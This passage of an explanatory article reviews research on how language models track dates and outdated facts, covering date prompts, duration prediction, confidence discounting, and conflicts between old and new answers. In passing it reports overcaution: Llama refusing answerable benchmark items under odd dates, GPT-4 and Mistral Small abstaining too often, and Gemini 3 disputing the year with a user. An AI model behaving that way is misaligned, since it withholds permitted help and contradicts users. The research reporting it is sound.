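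The two years also depend on different processes inside the model. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the activations, at the position of the year in the phrase, that controls the tense of the next word. When they copied its value from one year's prompt into another's, the tense changed to match the copied year. They found no pathway for the stated year that was consistent across wordings.

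They then tried to change the model's assumed year with the system prompt "The current year is", followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B fine-tuned with this kind of prompt stated the right year in 94.6% of the 351 cases. The year implied by its choice of tense matched in only six cases (1.7%), since it stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt. Without this fine-tuning, the stated year was right in 50.7% of cases.

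Results for larger and newer models were mixed:

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Tense-implied year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Other methods didn't move both years either. Fine-tuning on conversations with shifted years moved the year implied by tense exactly to the target in one of eight attempts. Direct edits to the model's weights could move either year, but moving one barely changed the other.

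Telling a model the date may still be useful despite these results. The experiment measured the tense of one word after a short phrase, and most of the target years were decades or centuries away from the training data. A deployed model usually has to account for a gap of a year or two. A model that can state the right date can also work out how long ago its cutoff was and reason about what may have changed, which van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test.

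Their results show that a correct answer to "What year is it?" is weak evidence that the date has affected anything else. A model might correctly state that it is 2026 and still write about a 2025 election as upcoming, or name last year's officeholder as confidently as before. Some models don't even accept the date. Gemini 3, for example, disputed the year with a user. Testing whether a date in the prompt helps a model estimate how likely a fact is to have changed would require varying the date and checking whether the model's confidence falls more for governors than for capitals.

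### Side effects of a date in the prompt

Many open models come with a template, code that turns a conversation into the model's input text, and the template often inserts today's date. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested whether that date affects answers that shouldn't depend on it. They ran six models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on 96 items from each of four benchmarks, which covered exam questions, school mathematics, instruction following and programming. They changed only the date, and the models always output the most probable next token, so repeated runs with the same date gave identical answers.

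When the date changed within the 2024 to 2026 range, a median of 6.6% of the items switched between right and wrong. These switches mostly canceled out, so scores moved by only about two percentage points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, and changing the number of prompts the computer processes at once, which has nothing to do with time, switched 4.2%. Most of the effect of realistic dates therefore looks like ordinary sensitivity to tiny changes. None of these dates significantly lowered any model's score compared with its baseline date.

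The researchers also searched about 3.7 million date strings, from the year 0 to 9999, for the ones that changed a model's output most. These dates caused large losses in the two Llama models but no statistically significant losses in the other four. Llama-3.2-3B lost up to 20.8 points on instruction following with a date in 1963. Llama-3.1-8B lost 28.1 points on mathematics with 1 May 1342 and 36.5 points on exam questions with 17 January 3846.

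Much of the loss came from refusals. For two of the benchmarks, Zahran and colleagues read all 41 items that Llama-3.2-3B got right at the baseline date but wrong at the damaging dates. The model had refused to answer 25 of them. Most refusals included no reason, but six mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. In one of those six, the model's response was that its knowledge "stopped in 1963".

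Llama's template prints a cutoff of December 2023 directly above today's date, so a date in 1941 or 1963 puts the present before the end of the training data. To see whether this contradiction caused the refusals, the researchers changed the cutoff line for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Cutoff line in the prompt | Loss on exam questions, dated 1941 | Loss on instruction following, dated 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
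| Changed to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Changed to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |

Removing the contradiction removed most of the loss, so the model was evidently responding to the two dates together. But the contradiction doesn't fully explain the loss. A cutoff in the year 3000 keeps the contradiction and still reduces the loss. The year 3846 comes after the cutoff and caused the largest loss, while 14 July of the same year caused none. The other four templates also contain a cutoff, and SmolLM3's places it directly above the date, yet those models showed no similar rise in refusals. Something in how Meta trained the Llama models probably matters too, but the experiments don't identify it.

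None of this is a good reason to leave out the date, since the harmful dates are decades or centuries away from any that a working clock would supply. A more ordinary risk is a wrong date in the prompt. Llama 3.1's template doesn't read the clock, and it gives today's date as 26 July 2024 unless other software supplies one. With that default and the printed cutoff of December 2023, the apparent elapsed time is always about seven months. For the post with h = 0.25, this gives a persistence probability of 0.86, even in December 2026, when the correct value is 0.47.

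## Predicting how long a fact will stay true

A model needs to know both how much time has passed since its cutoff and roughly how long a fact is likely to last to estimate whether the fact has changed. In 2023, Zhang and Choi had models predict how long a statement of fact stays true. For example, "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" has a duration of four years. The models they used are tiny by today's standards, but the same procedure can be used with other models.

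### Learning durations from dated records

Zhang and Choi took their training examples from two existing datasets, TimeQA and TimePre. TimeQA draws on Wikidata, a public database in which many entries carry dates, and covers 70 kinds of relation, such as where a person lived. In TimeQA, the duration of a fact is the time from the start of one answer to the start of the next. TimePre consists of sentences that state a duration, taken from CNN and Daily Mail articles, such as a report that a goalkeeper had signed a new 12-month contract. TimeQA supplied 11,708 training examples and TimePre supplied 24,089.

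The database labels give a fact a duration only once another answer has replaced it, so a post still occupied by its first holder contributes no duration. Long-lasting facts are therefore likely to be underrepresented, and a model trained on these labels may predict that facts will change sooner than they do.

The predictor was BERT-base, a small language model from 2018 that learned by filling in blanks. Zhang and Choi ended each statement with the word "lasting" and two blanks, one for a number and one for a unit. A small network then turned BERT's internal representation of the blanks into an estimate. They built two versions:

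- The classification model gives a probability to each of 13 durations, ranging from seconds to centuries.
- The regression model gives a single number, the logarithm of the duration in seconds. On this scale, predicting two years for a one-year fact is as bad as predicting twenty for a ten-year one.

They tested both on SituatedQA, a set of real search queries whose answers change over time. The best model's estimates were off by 8.15 years on average, compared with 10.61 for always guessing the average duration. A minority of very large errors evidently accounts for most of the model's average error, since the trained models got 65% of the durations right to within three years, compared with 11% for guessing the average.

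Training on the database worked far better than training on news for predicting how long a fact will stay true. The reverse was true for predicting how long general events last, such as a college tour. With common sense alone, a model can distinguish seconds from years but not one year from two. To estimate how long LeBron James will stay with his team, it has to know that he plays basketball and that players change teams every few years.

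### Discounting confidence by expected duration

The next step is to lower a system's confidence in answers that may have expired. If c is the original confidence and t the elapsed time, the two models lead to different rules:

- Classification: new confidence = c × P(duration ≥ t)
- Regression: new confidence = c if the predicted duration is longer than t, and 0 otherwise

The first rule multiplies memory by persistence, as described earlier, and calculates the persistence probability from the predicted durations. Suppose the classification model gives a fact a 10% chance of lasting one year, 30% for two years, 40% for five and 20% for ten. Three years after the cutoff, the chance it still holds is 40% + 20% = 60%, so a confidence of 0.8 falls to 0.48. A regression model that predicted four years would leave the confidence at 0.8 for four years and then drop it to zero.

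Zhang and Choi applied the rules to two question-answering systems built on 2018 data. T5 answered from memory, while DPR read passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. On 322 SituatedQA questions, T5 got 36.0% right when graded against the 2018 answers but only 17.4% against the 2021 answers, because 157 of the answers had changed. DPR's accuracy fell from 37.9% to 17.1%. The systems' confidence didn't fall with their accuracy, so their calibration error roughly doubled.

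| | T5: calibration error | T5: AUROC | DPR: calibration error | DPR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 answers | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 2021 answers, no discount | 0.265 | 0.766 | 0.433 | 0.629 |
| Same discount for every question | 0.180 | 0.757 | 0.259 | 0.627 |
| Regression rule | 0.185 | 0.709 | 0.268 | 0.601 |
| Classification rule | 0.131 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.654 |
| Zero confidence in every changed answer | 0.116 | 0.749 | 0.172 | 0.708 |

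The classification rule halved T5's calibration error, from 0.265 to 0.131, and cut DPR's from 0.433 to 0.235. It beat the regression rule even though the regression model's duration estimates were slightly better on average. The regression rule relies on a single estimate, so confidence in a good answer falls to zero if that estimate is a little too short. The classification rule avoids this by spreading probability over a range of durations.

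Most of the improvement in calibration came from being less confident about every answer after three years, rather than from knowing which facts are volatile. For comparison, Zhang and Choi subtracted the same amount from every confidence score, chosen so that total confidence fell as much as it did under the classification rule. This uniform reduction alone accounts for 63% of the improvement in calibration error for T5 and 88% for DPR. Discounting each question separately helped further, but for T5 it didn't improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

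The classification rule also helped DPR much more than T5 when the systems could abstain. For each system, Zhang and Choi chose a confidence threshold above which 55% of its answers were right in 2018. By 2021, 22.4% of DPR's answers above its threshold were right, and the classification rule raised that to 43.5%. The rule raised T5's figure from 27.2% to 29.3%, slightly below the 30.5% that the uniform discount achieved.

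In the last row of the table, setting confidence to zero for every answer known to have changed made T5's ranking slightly worse. Moving wrong answers to the bottom can't make a ranking worse, so T5 must have given the new answer to some of the changed questions. These may be accidental matches, where T5's answer was wrong in 2018 but correct in 2021.

### Why the start date matters

Both rules ignore a fact's age at the cutoff, and the error can be large. Suppose the fact in the example above was already four years old by then. Durations of one and two years are now impossible. If a is the fact's age at the cutoff, the persistence probability is

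S = P(duration ≥ a + t) / P(duration ≥ a)

After three years this is 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%, where the simpler rule gives 60%.

One of the errors Zhang and Choi list is of this kind. The dataset's answer to when a volcano last erupted in Iceland is 2010 as of 2018, and 19 March 2021 as of 2021. The duration model predicted that the older answer would last ten years, and only three had elapsed, so the answer was not discounted. Counted from 2010, the ten years would have ended in 2020. In an error in the opposite direction, the model predicted that the number of episodes of the television series *Touching Evil* would change within a year, but the series had ended.

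The evidence is also thin, with only 322 English questions and a single three-year gap, during which nearly half of the answers changed. A typical set of user questions would contain many more permanent facts, on which a uniform discount does the most unnecessary harm, so the test may understate the benefit of the per-question method.

### Looking up only what may have changed

A duration estimate can also be used to decide when to search. In a second experiment, Zhang and Choi let T5 answer from memory and called DPR, now with a Wikipedia copy from 2021, only if the duration model gave at least a 50% chance that the answer had changed. This system searched for 45.7% of the questions and answered 20.5% of all questions correctly, compared with 19.6% when it always searched and 17.4% when it never did.

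On 322 questions, those percentages correspond to 66, 63 and 56 right answers. Selective search matched constant search with fewer than half the lookups, but a difference of three questions is too small to show that it is more accurate. A similar setup, which chose between answers from the 2018 and 2021 copies of Wikipedia by comparing their discounted confidence, got 62 right while using the newer copy 45% of the time.

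Newer documents alone did little to improve calibration. DPR had a calibration error of 0.370 with the 2021 Wikipedia, higher than the 0.235 it reached with the old Wikipedia and discounted confidence.

Zhang and Choi also tried GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, on the same questions. The prompt gave the model's cutoff as September 2021 and the current date as 12 May 2023. By their count, GPT-4 abstained on 95% of the questions whose answers had changed and on 79% of those whose answers had not changed. They concluded that it abstained too often.

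Two details weaken that conclusion. First, any answer that mentioned the cutoff or real-time information counted as an abstention. A reply that named Joe Biden as president as of September 2021 and advised checking the news would have counted, even though it is a good answer for a stated date. Second, "changed" meant changed between 2018 and 2021, mostly before GPT-4's cutoff, so GPT-4 could have known the new answers. The test does suggest that GPT-4 added its warnings almost regardless of how volatile a fact was, since questions whose answers had recently changed drew warnings only 16 points more often.

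More recent assistants search selectively, at least in easy cases. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 about well-known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for over 90% of the news questions and for only two of the 200 well-known ones. Mistral Small searched for about 20% of the news questions and often abstained instead of searching.

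Part of this selectivity comes from the wording of the questions. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and only one of the other questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan score the models from −1 to 1, roughly by counting the news questions on which a model searched and answered correctly and subtracting those on which it failed to search. The two selective models scored about 0.84 on questions with a cue and 0.58 on those without. The news questions were also about new events, so the models had no old answer to repeat. A question about a post whose holder has changed is harder, because the model can produce a plausible name from memory and the wording may not hint at a change.

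### Sorting questions into stable and changing

A simpler approach is to ask only whether an answer changes at all. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) built EverGreenQA, a set of 4,757 questions in seven languages. Most came from users of an AI chat assistant, and GPT-4.1 generated 1,449 more. Trained linguists labeled each question "evergreen" if its answer stays the same and "mutable" if it changes. For example, a question about the largest lakes on Earth is evergreen, while one about Mike Tyson's age is mutable.

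The researchers first showed 12 models ten examples and asked them to classify the test questions. They report a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. Random guessing scores 0.637.

| Model | Average F1 over seven languages |
|---|---|
| EG-E5, the trained classifier | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
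| Phi-3 medium (128k version) | 0.366 |

The better models of early 2025 could thus tell most changing answers from stable ones when asked. The comparison with the trained classifier may understate how well the models did by a little, because their instructions didn't match the linguists' definition. The linguists treated a fact as established if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years, whereas the instructions defined a mutable answer as one that typically changes over "several years or less". An answer that changes every 15 years fits neither definition well, and only the classifier had thousands of examples showing where the linguists drew the line.

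The models' uncertainty was much less informative. For 11 of the models, Pletenev and colleagues measured perplexity and token entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On 400 questions, half of them mutable, the correlations with the labels ranged from 0.17 to 0.35, so even the strongest accounts for about an eighth of the variation. The team sees a weak tendency for larger models to do better, but Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.33 and the 70B version only about 0.2.

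This is expected if token probabilities mostly reflect memory uncertainty. A model that has read a prime minister's name ten thousand times will produce it with great confidence, however soon the next election is. When asked, the model can say that prime ministers change, but this knowledge has little effect on the probability it assigns to the name.

EG-E5 is a small classifier built on E5, a multilingual model that turns text into numerical representations. It has trouble with superlatives, treating "the biggest star in the sky" as fixed and "the oldest currency" as changeable. It also makes mistakes about living people, classifying the number of books Stephen King has written as permanent. These mistakes about people are hard to avoid using only the question, because the answer can change until the person dies, and the classifier has no information about who is alive or what year it is.

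Pletenev and colleagues tried the classifier in three roles, with mixed results. The first was predicting whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the best version used the evergreen score, but the gains were small. The best AUROC with the score was at most three points higher than the best without it on any dataset, and on one dataset it was lower. Alone, the score had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. Only about a tenth of the questions in those datasets were mutable, which limited how much the score could help.

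The second use was cleaning up test sets. The classifier flagged 18% of the questions in Natural Questions, a widely used benchmark. One of them asks for the city of the next Winter Olympics, and the stored answer is Beijing. The paper gives Milan as the answer in 2025, but those Games took place in February 2026, so that correction is also out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that in more than half of its comparisons, old labels marked factually correct answers wrong at a rate above 10%.

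The third was explaining when GPT-4o searches the web. Its searches correlated at 0.66 or higher with both the linguists' labels and the classifier's predictions, but at 0.36 or lower with every measure of uncertainty. However, the uncertainty was measured on the 11 other models, and GPT-4o's own confidence might have predicted its searches better.

### What a yes-or-no label loses

A yes-or-no label for whether a fact can change is nearly enough for cleaning a benchmark, but not for estimating whether an answer is still right, because it doesn't account for elapsed time. The label "mutable" covers both a share price and a post that changes hands every four years on average. A month after the cutoff, the remembered share price is almost certainly wrong, while the officeholder has a 98% chance of still being there, assuming a constant hazard. After four years that chance is 37%, but the label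 is the same. Facts labelled "evergreen" can also change. If a kind of fact lasts 25 years on average, about a third of such facts will have changed after ten years under the same assumption.

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) introduces RecencyQA, a dataset that sorts 4,031 questions into 12 classes by the expected time until the answer changes, from within an hour to never. It is the closest thing to a recent test of models' own estimates of how long a fact will stay true. Six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2025 or earlier, had to pick the class from the question alone. The best, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class 52% of the time, and the right class or a neighboring one 79% of the time. Qwen 2.5 72B reached 81% with neighboring classes counted when it reasoned step by step.

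Predicting a neighboring duration class can be a minor or a serious error, depending on how much time has passed since the cutoff. Confusing "a few years" with "many years" hardly matters after a month, but it matters a great deal after three years.

Llama 3.3 70B classified each question 13 times, and the most common class became the label. Graduate students checked 240 questions and agreed with the label 76% of the time. A score of 52% therefore measures agreement with Llama's estimates, whereas Zhang and Choi scored predictions against the dates when answers actually changed. RecencyQA used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help with other labels but didn't test their duration estimates, so its results don't directly measure how well stronger models estimate durations.

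The answers to some questions don't change at a fixed rate. The leader of the Olympic medal table changes by the hour during the Games but not between them. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma such questions in two different contexts, each calling for a different class. Gemma was right in 47% of the first contexts and 45% of the second, but it was right in both for only 15% of the questions. If the two results were independent, that figure would have been 21%. Gemma apparently tended to give the same estimate for a question in both contexts.

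In *Chronocept* (Goel, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), annotators described how a statement's validity rises and falls after publication as a curve, using three numbers for its peak, width and lopsidedness. This allows for statements that become most relevant some time after they appear. But the paper treats the area under the curve between two dates as the probability that the statement holds throughout that period. By that definition, a fact certain to hold for two years would have a probability of 2. The curves may be useful for judging relevance, but they can't serve as persistence probabilities.

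### Different rates for different kinds of fact

Where dated records exist, nobody has to guess durations from the wording of a question. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, estimates them with survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. The method also uses facts that haven't changed yet, counting each as having lasted at least until now, which fills the gap in Zhang and Choi's labels. A fact with no history borrows the estimate of similar facts. The persistence probability takes the Weibull form:

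S = exp(−(t/τ)^κ)

Here τ sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. Setting κ = 1 gives the constant hazard again. With κ below 1, a fact becomes less likely to change as it ages. If τ is four years and κ is 0.5, a new fact has a 61% chance of staying true through its first year, but one that has lasted nine years has a 92% chance of staying true through its tenth.

Karhade studied 1,163 simulated patient records and the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles. In every group of facts except chemotherapy drugs, κ was below 1, which means the facts in the group appeared less likely to change as they aged. Dean and Kanazawa had expected many conditions to become more likely to change with age. Both can be right, because a group may mix quick-changing and lasting facts. The quick-changing ones drop out early, so the remaining facts look less likely to change with age even if no single fact's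 hazard falls. The simulator's rules also partly determine how long facts last in the patient records.

One finding is that using a single decay rate for all facts made retrieval 18 times worse than ignoring age, because it ranked old but permanent facts, such as a genetic test result from five years ago, too low.

Syed and colleagues reached a similar result with Chronofy, their system for weighting documents by age. For each kind of fact, they tried a range of decay rates and kept the one that ranked documents best. In hospital records, the best rate was zero for diagnoses, 0.001 for vital signs and prescriptions, and 0.05 for laboratory results. These rates are search engine settings, not hazards. If they were hazards, they would imply that blood pressure stays the same fifty times as long as laboratory results, which is false.

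Favoring the newest document made results worse in all three of their tests. On a large database of news events, it cut the ranking score from 0.197 to 0.105, while a fitted decay rate raised it to 0.293. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 897 news questions from retrieved articles, favoring the newest ones lowered its accuracy from 45.0% to 38.1%. For a question about March 2024, an article from March 2024 is usually a better source than one from last week, and favoring articles written close to the date the question was about raised accuracy to 48.8%. However, the researchers supplied that date, and when the software had to work it out from the question, accuracy was 45.9%.

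## When a model has learned both the old answer and the new one

When a model names a former officeholder, the post may have changed hands after the training cutoff, but sometimes it changed hands well before. For example, the model from the first section, whose training data ends in January 2026, might name Rishi Sunak as UK prime minister. Keir Starmer replaced Sunak in July 2024, so the training text covers the handover and the eighteen months after it. The model may have learned both names and still produce the older one.

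Choosing between the old answer and the new one is a case of memory uncertainty, because the old answer was already wrong at the cutoff. Discounting for possible change since then barely helps. Suppose someone asks a model a month after the cutoff who a company's chief executive is, and the model is 90% confident in a person who left a year before the cutoff. For a post with h = 0.25, the persistence probability is 0.98, so the discounted confidence is still 88%.

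Adding a date to the question can show whether a model has learned the newer answer. If the model answers "Sunak" to the plain question but "Starmer" to "As of January 2026, who was the UK prime minister?", it had learned the newer name. If it answers "Sunak" both times, it may never have learned of the handover. No date can help it recall Andy Burnham's premiership, which began after the training data ended.

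In some of the wrong answers that Elbadry and colleagues counted, the model named someone who had left before the cutoff, but their counts don't show how often it had also learned a later name.

### Testing 8,746 handovers

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, set out to separate answers a model never learned from answers that lose out to an older one. They call the second case parametric temporal conflict, and define it by two conditions:

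- P(old answer | question) > P(new answer | question)
- P(new answer | question with a date) ≫ P(old answer | question with a date)

A filter then removes facts the model seems never to have learned. It keeps a fact only if the new answer, after the dated question, has an average log-probability of at least −3 per token, or about 5% per token. This threshold is low, so a three-token name can pass with a total probability of one in 8,000.

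The facts are 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024, taken from Wikidata and covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Software checked that each term began when the previous one ended and that the earlier holder had served for a minimum period. The researchers compared the probabilities that four base models gave to the names of the earlier and later holders.

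| | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, as a share of retained facts | 4.1% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Number of conflicts | 101 | 248 | 481 | 596 |
| Newer name recovered by a date prefix | 61% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Newer name recovered by asking for the current fact | 42% | 28% | 15% | 19% |
| Answers flipped by activation patching | 72% | 85% | 82% | 82% |
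| AUROC of the automatic detector | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The filter kept 28% of the handovers for the smallest model and 66% for Llama. Heads of state had the highest conflict rates, from 6.6% to 23.5% depending on the model. These rates don't measure how often users would encounter the problem, since every fact in the set had changed.

Before filtering, the models preferred the older name in 53 to 54% of all handovers, so they had no strong general bias toward older answers. The handovers come from only about 5,450 countries, companies, teams and other bodies, so some posts appear more than once, and the "newer" name in an earlier handover may have been out of date by the cutoff.

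### How much a date recovers

The recovery figures of 61 to 81% are less independent than they look. Hossain and colleagues had selected these cases because one dated question, "As of [date], who was…", favored the newer name. The recovery test instead put a date in front of the original question, so it measures how well the effect carries over to a second wording. That wording failed in 19 to 39% of the cases where the first had worked.

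A specific date still did much better than an instruction to give the "current, most up-to-date fact", which recovered 15 to 42%. The researchers used the Wikidata record to choose a date within the newer holder's term, but someone who needs the answer doesn't have that record. The model's cutoff date is the natural substitute, though it would need its own test.

Some of the conflicts may be noise. On average across the handovers, adding a date raised the newer name's probability per token by only about 9 to 20%, and when two names are almost equally probable, any change of wording can reverse their order. Counting how often a date flips the preference the wrong way, from the newer name to the older, would show how much noise there is.

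The method also scores only two given names. When the base models wrote freely, they often continued with something other than a name, such as a definition, and no intervention reliably made them name the newer holder.

### Transplanting the model's internal state

A model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Activation patching copies some of these activations from one run of the model into another. The researchers ran the dated question and saved one layer's activations at the last token. They then ran the undated question, replaced that layer's activations with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes to the newer name, the copied activations were enough to change it.

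Patching at the most effective layer flipped 72 to 85% of the answers. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the preference for the older name is located in a band of upper layers. That conclusion may be too strong, because by the upper layers the activations at the last token already contain most of what determines the next word. Llama's most effective layer was its last, where patching comes close to copying the answer.

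A narrower transplant had much less effect. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four small models on contradictory biographies of invented people and patched only attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. In GPT-2 XL, copying attention from a model trained without the contradictions flipped 21% of the answers about invented people and, at the same layer, 9% of the answers about real subjects. They too found that the conflict appeared only in the last few layers.

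Hossain and colleagues also computed the average change that a date makes to the activations and added it to undated runs. This flipped 29 to 62% of the conflicts, while a random change of the same size flipped 18 to 31%. The direction of the change therefore matters, but the random result suggests that many of the preferences were weak. For Mistral and Llama, the random change flipped conflicts more often than asking for the current fact did.

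All these tests started from known conflicts. To find conflicts automatically, the researchers trained a probe on the activations from the undated question. Its AUROC was near chance, between 0.47 and 0.66, and at the main threshold it caught 3 to 23% of the conflicts. Elbadry and colleagues' probe targets facts that changed after the cutoff, which is a different task. For now, asking the question again with a date is a better check than probing the activations.

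A fixed list of problem facts wouldn't work either. Of the 1,287 handovers that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four. This small overlap is what one would expect of a memory problem.

Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared only 38. Hossain and colleagues suggest from this that the recency of the training data matters more than a common design. But the Qwen models had far fewer conflicts to share, and in both pairs the overlap is close to 40% of the conflicts found in the model that had fewer.

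### Telling right dates from wrong ones

A date can help only if the model has linked its answers to the right periods. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested this link with the TimeStress dataset. It contains 2,003 well-known facts that held for more than three years and were over by 2021, such as Barack Obama's presidency. Each comes with about 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones, given as years, months or exact days.

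A model passes a comparison if it gives the answer a higher probability after a question with a correct date than after the same question with a wrong one. For example, "Barack Obama" should be more probable after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than after the same question about 1998. Among 18 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the top five passed 72 to 83% of the comparisons, but the most consistent model, Gemma-2-27B-it, passed every comparison for only 6% of the facts. When the dates were only years, that figure was about 10%.

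Passing every comparison is a strict standard. Each fact involves roughly 270 comparisons, so a model that passed each one with 99% probability, independently of the others, would pass all of them for only about 7% of facts. The 6% therefore doesn't mean the model is usually wrong about dates.

Models sometimes preferred dates far from the true period, though one would expect them to be unsure mainly about the years around a handover. Even for facts on which a model passed at least 95% of the comparisons, 9% of the wrong dates it preferred were at least three times the fact's duration from the middle of the true period, which is 24 years or more for an eight-year presidency.

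The form of the date mattered too. When one of the five most consistent models was perfect on a fact with one type of date, such as years, it failed with another type in 38% of cases. A dated question that changes a model's answer is therefore worth repeating with the date in another form. The facts were popular, so results would probably be worse for obscure ones.

### Why the older answer might win

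The usual hypothesis is that the older answer appears more often in the training text. If one chief executive served for eight years and the successor had been in office for one year at the cutoff, equal coverage per year would give the older name eight times as many mentions. A model that reproduced those proportions would give the successor a probability of 11% when asked an undated question. Adding a date to the question would shift the balance toward text from the final year, where the successor's name is more common.

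On this account, part of the problem is that the question doesn't specify a year. Base models continue text that could have been written in any year, and the older name was correct for most of those years. A stronger link between facts and dates would help, which is one argument for training on dated text.

Hossain and colleagues tested the hypothesis only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families, without counting the mentions. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021, and Llama, whose training data extends later, still had many for handovers from 2022 to 2024. This pattern fits the hypothesis, since a late handover leaves less time for text about the new holder to accumulate, but other differences between the models could also explain it.

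Experiments that train models further on new facts give mixed evidence. *Carpe Diem* (2023) found that models trained on successive versions of Wikipedia failed to forget outdated facts because the new text changed their weights too little. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre taught eight small open models invented facts, then trained them on the same sentences with new answers. The models switched to the new answers and almost stopped giving the old ones. But when asked whether an old answer was correct, they still confirmed it, as well as the new one.

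So a model doesn't always give the older answer, and the order of training probably matters as well as the number of mentions. A direct test would vary how often each answer appears while keeping everything else the same. The result also suggests a weakness in checking with yes-or-no questions, because a model may confirm both names.

### Are changeable facts easier or harder to correct?

Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about whether a model that has stored several answers to a question is more or less likely to adopt the correct one when a document provides it.

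*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested six 7-billion-parameter models on 35 kinds of relation, some changeable and some fixed. The models were less accurate and less confident on changeable facts. Llama-2's average confidence was 0.28 on these and 0.55 on fixed facts with a single answer. The researchers then gave the models a false replacement in the form "Imagine that…" and asked for the fact again. Llama-2 adopted the replacement for 73% of changeable facts and 57% of fixed ones, and most of the other models showed the same pattern.

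In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead altered the answer in a Wikipedia passage. Llama-2 switched to the altered answer for 78% of fixed facts but only 61% of changeable ones, and two other 7B models also switched less often on changeable facts. The models' repeated answers varied in meaning about as much for changeable facts as for fixed ones, although the researchers had expected conflicting memories to increase that variation.

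Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, reproduced both results and then tried each method on the other dataset. MuLan's finding held up under DynamicQA's measures, while DynamicQA's held up only partly under MuLan's. One likely reason is that DynamicQA used Wikidata edit counts to identify changeable facts. Of its 2,495 "temporal" facts, 1,369 had only two edits. Some concerned relations that can't really change, such as who directed a film, so the edits may have been corrections.

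MuLan's result didn't hold for all model sizes, though. Among three Gemma 3 models, only the 4B model adopted replacements clearly more often for changeable facts than for unchangeable ones. The 1B and 12B models adopted them at almost the same rate for both. Dey and colleagues leave open whether a supplied document reliably resolves such conflicts.

### Larger and newer models

Hossain and colleagues' models are small, date from 2024 and were not trained for conversation. A current assistant is post-trained to answer questions about the present, usually has today's date in its prompt, and can reason or search before it answers. These differences should make it more likely to give the newer name. Greater size alone may not, since the 7B Qwen model had a higher conflict rate than the 1.5B one, which shares its design and training data.

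*When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, 2025) provides the closest evidence on larger models. It tested 12 open and commercial models on facts from Amazon and Microsoft cloud updates and World Health Organization outbreak reports. It set the correct answers according to each model's cutoff, so later changes can't explain the errors. The models were up to 31% less accurate on these facts than on facts that don't change. As *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) notes, the models often wrote an outdated answer even when they could pick the current one from a list, which suggests that they had learned both.

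The evidence for more recent models is less direct. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a given song held a given position in the US music charts in a given week. Both models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position a week earlier or later. GPT 5.4 leaned toward earlier weeks, while Gemini's errors were roughly symmetric. Chart positions change every week and few people write about them, so a model that mixes up neighboring weeks could still name the right prime minister.

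## What a model's internal states reveal about outdated facts

When someone new takes over a post after a model's cutoff, the model can't recall the new name, however the question is worded. But its activations might still indicate that the name it remembers is out of date. Elbadry and colleagues looked for such a signal in six small open models. Their probe separated questions whose answers had changed after the cutoff from those whose answers hadn't, with an average AUROC of 0.87. Measures of the model's confidence did little better than guessing on the same task.

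The result is puzzling because a model's training data can't include reports of events that happened after the data ended. The probe must be using something in the question or in older text, and the probe's practical value depends partly on what that is.

### Questions, labels and categories

The 3,511 questions cover 1,342 facts about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. Each question includes a year between 2010 and 2026. The reference answers come from a copy of Wikidata dated 27 April 2026, which includes each holder's start and end dates. The six models have 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

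A fact has drifted, by the definition given earlier, if its recorded answer differs between the cutoff and the snapshot date. In the paper's appendix, a question has drifted if the person who held the post in the year asked about took over after the cutoff. The two rules can give different results. If a post changed hands only in 2025, a question about 2024 has drifted for a model with a 2022 cutoff under the first rule but not under the second.

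Software compared each answer with the list of everyone who had held the post and sorted the answers into five categories. The examples are from Llama-2:

| Category | Drifted? | Whom the model named | Example |
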